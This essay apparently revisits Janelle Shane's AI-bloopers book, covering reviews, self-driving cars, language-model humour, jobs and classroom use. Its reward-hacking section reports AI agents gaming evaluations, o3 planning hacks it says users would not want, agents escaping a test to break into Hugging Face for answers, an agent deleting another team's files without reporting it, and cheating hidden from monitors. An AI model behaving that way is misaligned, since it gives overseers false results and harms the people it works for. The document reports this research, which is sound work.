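METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted, so it wasn't saying "no" automatically. METR contrasts this with older cases, such as an AI that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* with no general knowledge of what the game's objects were or how people meant it to be played. Ignorance could explain the behaviour of that system and of Krcah's creatures, but not o3's behaviour on the graphics task. One possible excuse is that o3 treated the tasks as puzzles in which unconventional solutions were welcome.

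If so, plain instructions should have helped. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. With the original wording, o3 planned a hack in 16 runs. When METR told it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned one in 19 runs, according to the table reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The difference could be due to chance, so the instruction probably did no harm, but it didn't solve the problem. In a later test of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% with explicit prohibitions and threats of failure.

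These results also count against the idea that AI systems obey literally, since a system that did exactly what people asked would have stopped when they asked it to. Shane's principle holds only if "what we ask" means the reward function used in training, not the words of the request. This distinction didn't arise for Krcah's creatures, because their score was their only instruction. A language model has both a reward function in training and requests in words, and the two can conflict.

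Models are also less consistently aware of what the user wants than the o3 result suggests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some reward hacking in large models is as innocent as any example in the book. MIRI recounts how OpenAI trained a model with a reward function that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its output to train further models, and several models became fixated on goblins.

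### Learning what the grader wants

A high score doesn't reveal whether a model was trying to do the task well or trying to please whatever was grading it, because the two usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while the developers prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and computed

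grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions in copy 1) − (rate of list comprehensions in copy 2).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. Two opposed copies are important because a single copy might write more comprehensions just from having read so much about them.

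Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's preference between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The late version's decision to keep or break that promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

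The released o3 did have safety training, so these figures don't describe it. They do show a tendency that a worm-sized network couldn't have, since a model must represent its grader's preferences separately from everyone else's before it can favor them. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this tendency from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, without reasoning about rewards, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Their definition also leaves open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. The second would be close to the film plot that Shane dismissed.

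Another incident that month also resembled a film plot. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. This was reward hacking, with no sign of a revolt against humanity. But it weakens Shane's argument about the cake, which assumes that the easiest route to a goal will be harmless. How easy a route is depends on the AI's abilities, and these agents were able to break in.

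### Cheating rates in December 2026

The newest models are not the worst reward hackers, so greater capability does not always bring more reward hacking. AISI found no clear trend with capability in either direction. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The case resembles the emptied list in Shane's book.

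| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models know far more about people than an earthworm does, so "not smart enough" can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the top and bottom of the table. The strength of the search can't explain it alone either, because GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and cheated least. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that much depends on how a developer trains its models. The safety researchers' argument needs the same qualification, since a stronger system can find more loopholes, but its training partly determines whether it uses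 them.

A low rate may also be less reassuring than it looks. METR warned in 2025 that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and that a sudden absence of blatant cheating would call for closer checks. Hiding from a test doesn't take intelligence. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of simple digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they encountered them.

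## Reviews, forecasts and classroom use since 2019

Early reviewers enjoyed the jokes, and some argued that readers could learn from them. Margaret Harris reviewed the book for Physics World in August 2020, when physicists were already using machine learning to spot gravitational waves and to pick the best LED phosphor from a list of 100,000 compounds. She recommended it to them as a guide to how such programs fail, and wrote that Shane's bloopers "have points as well as punchlines". One of Harris's examples is clam frosting, which she attributes partly to the recipe network's short memory. She also quotes Shane's defence of the silliness, which is that an AI makes the same sorts of mistake when it draws a cat as when it sorts medical images, but everyone notices a cat with six legs. The sheep network and the skin-cancer network that relied on rulers support this, since only the sheep mistakes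 were funny but both networks had learned a shortcut.

Harris added that algorithms could summarise a sports match but could not write book reviews, "at least for now". The qualification was sensible, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a book review on request.

A reviewer in the New York Journal of Books, writing in about July 2020, thought the book should be mandatory reading for policy makers, but complained that Shane warns against using AI for problems that are "too hard" or that need "critical thinking" without defining either term. The complaint is fair. In her first chapter, Shane illustrates "too hard" with a start-up that screens job candidates from short video interviews. The AI would have to follow jokes, tone, cultural references and news more recent than its training data. The example shows why hiring is hard, but it doesn't help a policy maker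 tell whether another problem is too hard.

Two mistakes in the same review suggest that the book's vocabulary can be difficult to retain, though they may be the reviewer's alone. The review describes overfitting as generalising too much, but an overfitted model has matched its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. It also uses "generative adversarial network" for a program that practises against a copy of itself. The term refers to a pair of networks, one of which makes fakes while the other tries to detect them.

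The Christian Science Monitor's April 2020 review, *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, highlighted an algorithm that had to write programs that used as little power as possible and produced programs that were permanently asleep. The reviewer found the book comforting because it persuaded them that people's jobs were safe from AI in "the near future". Part of the evidence was an estimate that 40% of European start-ups claiming to develop AI in 2019 didn't use any. That figure shows how much companies exaggerated, but it has little bearing on what AI could do a few years later. Shane was less reassuring, and ended her first chapter by saying that AI is more efficient than people at plenty of tasks.

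Reviewers complained mostly about repetition. In shkspr.mobi's *Book Review* (2024), the blogger Terence Eden wrote that the constant lists of daft things an AI had said grew tiresome and felt "like padding". Kara.Reviews' *Review of You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* criticized the repetition of some explanations and the lack of a central human story, though the reviewer laughed out loud and thought the examples more persuasive than a technical account. Unlike a single joke, a list shows that the network produced more than one lucky line. But Shane chose the entries, so even a long list doesn't show how much dull output she left out.

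### Is driving narrow enough?

Shane's rule that AI does best on narrow tasks doesn't specify how narrow a task has to be. In *Many of us thought we’d be riding around in AI-driven cars*, an extract that TED published the day after the book came out, Shane (2019) called it "an open question" whether the AI of the day could solve driving or whether it would take something more.

Shane had good reasons for thinking that driving might be a narrow enough task for AI. How a car should steer now doesn't depend on what happened five minutes ago, so a short memory is no great handicap. Companies can collect examples by paying people to drive, and can simulate many more. But a car may meet things that weren't in its training, such as parades, sinkholes, lava and escaped emus. In Australia, kangaroos confused Volvo's animal-detection system, a case Shane mistakenly attributes to Volkswagen. Some companies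 reported that a person had to take over only once every few thousand miles, but ordinary things could cause these takeovers. One car mistook overhanging branches for an obstacle, and another classified an intersection as having too many pedestrians.

Shane didn't think that human backup solved the problem. In a fatal crash in March 2018, a self-driving car's AI classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and identified her as a pedestrian only when it had 1.3 seconds left to brake. The designers had turned off the car's emergency braking because they were relying on a backup driver, but the system had no way to alert the driver, who had spent many uneventful hours in the car. Shane concluded that self-driving cars might need either much more flexible AI or a compromise at level 4 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale, where a car needs no driver on a controlled route but can't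 go everywhere.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs level 4 robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel but only within set service areas. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

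On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops (November 2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

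The closure closely resembles one of the hazards Shane listed, emergency signs with unusual instructions. It doesn't contradict the crash figures. Shane had noted that an AI driver never gets tired, never drives aggressively and reacts at once, and these qualities prevent ordinary crashes even if the car handles unusual situations badly. But unlike one person's mistake, a software failure can affect a whole fleet, which may be why several cars misread the closure. Driving has turned out to be a narrow enough task for a safe taxi service on city streets. Freeways were still causing trouble in November 2026, and no company sells a level 5 car, which could drive anywhere.

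### The pickup lines again, with GPT-3

A major change since 2019 is that a single network can now do many tasks. Shane encountered this early, when she repeated her 2017 pickup-line experiment for the paperback. She had put this off for years. "More competent means more humanlike, which in this case means worse," she wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web's *These GPT-3 pick-up lines are better than the sleaze and cheese* (2021). She also worried that newer networks would copy lines from the internet.

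The book's picture of AI as a set of single-purpose programs was out of date by the summer of 2020, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-3. To generate pickup lines in 2017, Shane had needed to collect examples and train char-rnn on them. GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of internet text, so she did neither. She typed the headline of an imaginary article, "These are the top pickup lines of 2021! Amaze your crush and get results!", and the model continued it. According to Vice, she also typed the number 1, which made a list the most likely continuation. Given a different opening, the same model could write computer code or video game dialogue. Ullmann explained at the time that it didn't need retraining for each new task.

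Shane tried four sizes of the model. Ada, the smallest, continued the headline as if it headed a shopping page, with items such as "2017 Rugboat 2-tone Neck Tie Shirt". Babbage, somewhat larger, produced "Will you marry me?" with advice on when to say it. Curie's output was the closest to what Shane called "depressing online pickup line lists". DaVinci, the largest, produced "I will briefly summarize the plot of Back to the Future II for you."

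Shane explains that better models are less funny because they learn to predict human writing more accurately. Char-rnn predicted it poorly, and its mistakes made its pickup lines charming. A better network makes fewer mistakes, so its output is closer to the average human pickup line, and a large one can also memorise whole lines. She later told Scientific American that a current model would probably produce "a depressing remix" of existing lines.

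Her 2021 results support this only in part. DaVinci was more competent than Curie, but Curie sounded most like the lists she dreaded. DaVinci's line about the film is grammatical, and it is funny because nobody would say it to a stranger. The comparison uses only a few lines, which Shane selected, so it can't establish how humour changes with model size.

Lawrence Evalyn reached a similar view by comparing machine-generated messages for candy hearts, which are sweets printed with short phrases. Evalyn (2023), in *The Post-‘Weirdness’ Era of Machine-Generated Jokes*, a talk given at Northeastern University, compared ChatGPT's attempts with those char-rnn produced for Shane's blog in 2018 after training on 366 real messages. Evalyn described commercial AIs as "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures", and argued that context makes "LOVE FARTS" less funny than "STANK LOVE". If this is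 right, the joke depends partly on the audience believing that the machine was trying to be romantic. That effect is lost when a model produces a rude message because someone asked for a funny one.

### Jobs

A program that can attempt many kinds of task matters more for employment than one that only generates ice cream names. The Remote Labor Index measures this broader ability fairly directly, by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic's own table puts Claude Opus 5.5 and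 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

The Monitor's reviewer was therefore right for several years. The 2.5% figure came almost six years after the book, and "the near future" can hardly mean much longer than that. A client still has to find out which projects the agent got wrong, and remote freelancing excludes work that must be done in person, so the 41.3% figure does not mean that AI has taken two fifths of freelance jobs.

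Studies of actual employment in 2026 disagree about how much has changed, and most of the concern is about young people:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*.
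- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

The Canadian study found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy. That alone would not explain why exposed occupations did worse than the rest in France, but it might explain part of the difference if employers in those occupations had hired too many people beforehand. None of the three found mass unemployment, so the reassurance the reviewer took from the book still holds for most workers, though it is least secure for people starting out in office jobs.

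### Shane's later view of correct answers

Shane looked back at the book in an interview with Scientific American, *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. The interview's date is uncertain, but it discusses the spotless giraffe born in 2023, and the magazine printed it under a different title in a special edition around March 2025. She described progress since her first experiments as incremental, though with many increments and millions of dollars' worth of computing. She said the kinds of mistake had been the same from the beginning, which was why she had been willing to write a book in 2019 while the technology was changing so quickly. She thought further training had removed much of the surface nastiness from the models' output, but that bias in the underlying data still had measurable effects.

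People also still read too much into generated text. Some users took a chatbot's account of its own thoughts and feelings as evidence that it was sentient. In reply, Shane asked GPT-3 to answer as if it were secretly a squirrel, and it described a squirrel's life convincingly. Her experiment shows that such descriptions are poor evidence of sentience, because a model can produce them whether or not they are true. It doesn't settle whether an AI could be sentient.

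Shane hadn't predicted that people would sell bad AI-generated text. People were using AI to write and sell mushroom-hunting guides, and some of the advice was dangerous. In 2016, nobody would have cooked from her AI-generated recipes by mistake. By the time of the interview, AI text was coherent and companies were presenting chatbots as a way to look things up, so readers had more reason to trust a wrong answer.

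Shane concluded that generative AI is a bad choice for anything "where having the correct answer would be important", because training teaches a model to produce text that is probable and sounds correct, with nothing to tie it to the facts. She was happier with voicemail transcription, where a listener can get the gist from an imperfect transcript and play the message if it matters.

Mathematics is a hard test of this rule, since one false step invalidates a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow wrote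 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Shane's statement is wrong as a general rule, but the proofs fit part of her reasoning because their correctness doesn't depend on the model's reliability. If a model proposes a hundred plausible steps and ninety are false, Lean will reject those ninety. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, because a checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, just as the tests for the sorting program accepted an empty list. Shane described the same arrangement in the interview when she praised drug research in which AI suggests promising combinations and scientists test them in the laboratory.

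Her account of training is also now incomplete. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving a mathematical problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests, so at least some of its training depends on correctness. Nobody has a comparable automatic test for whether a plant is poisonous to dogs. For questions like that, her warning still makes sense, even if newer models answer more of them correctly.

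The proofs are harder to reconcile with a forecast in the book. Shane wrote that stories of AI disaster assume a level of critical thinking and humanlike understanding that AIs would not have "for the foreseeable future". She doesn't define critical thinking, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast failed. But few readers in 2019 would have expected a program without critical thinking to settle a major open question in computer science.

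### Readers after ChatGPT

By 2024 Eden found the book "somewhat dated" because it had come out just before large language models became popular. But he thought its "fundamentals" were still sound, especially the warning that bad data leads to bad results, and he hoped for an updated version in a few years. The writer Derek Sivers read the book in June 2023, rated it nine out of ten and called it a great introduction to AI.

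A librarian who reviewed the book on LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue and review books, had left it unread for years until ChatGPT became a regular topic at work. ChatGPT even came up several times in an interview with a candidate for a library job. The librarian found the book still very useful, but finished it unable to picture what training an AI looks like, and looked for a newer book by Shane but found none. Hachette lists a paperback dated 23 March 2021, and there seems to be no later revised edition.

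These readers are a small, self-selected group, and they agree more on the book's value as an introduction than on its accuracy about current systems. Using it as an introduction is reasonable, because its sheep example shows why a model fails on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't cover chatbots that search the web or agents that write software.

### In the classroom

Two American college courses are known to have used the book. Carolyn Anderson made it the main textbook for CS 232, her artificial intelligence course at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. About three quarters of each assignment was Python programming. Most of the weekly readings came from Shane's book, and students answered short questions on the readings. For the technical material, Anderson used Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook.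 The pairing makes sense because Shane explains why a method fails but doesn't teach readers to program it.

By autumn 2026 Anderson had replaced Shane's book with Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, which is about how societies can shape AI, and had added a textbook on language processing. She gives no reason in her syllabus, and the change does not necessarily mean she thought Shane's book was obsolete.

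In spring 2024, CS19/PHIL27, a joint computer science and philosophy course at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, gave students a scan of the book's first chapter. Swarthmore's *CS19/PHIL27 Schedule* lists Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* as the only book they had to buy. Teachers have also recommended Shane's book to one another. Portland Community College's *A bibliography*, a list for a group of its faculty, includes it as a "mathless overview" of machine learning, but the list mixes books the group had read with further suggestions.

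Other classes used Shane's blog or invited her to speak, which doesn't show that they read the book. Texas middle-school pupils sent her ice-cream flavours in 2018, before the book was published. In December 2021 Annette Vee's graduate course on automated writing hosted a public question-and-answer session with Shane, which the University of Pittsburgh advertised. Two courses are too few to show wide adoption, and no common-reading programme, in which a college asks all its new students to read the same book, is known to have chosen it. No library guide has been confirmed to list the book, and no course has been confirmed to have assigned the TED talk.
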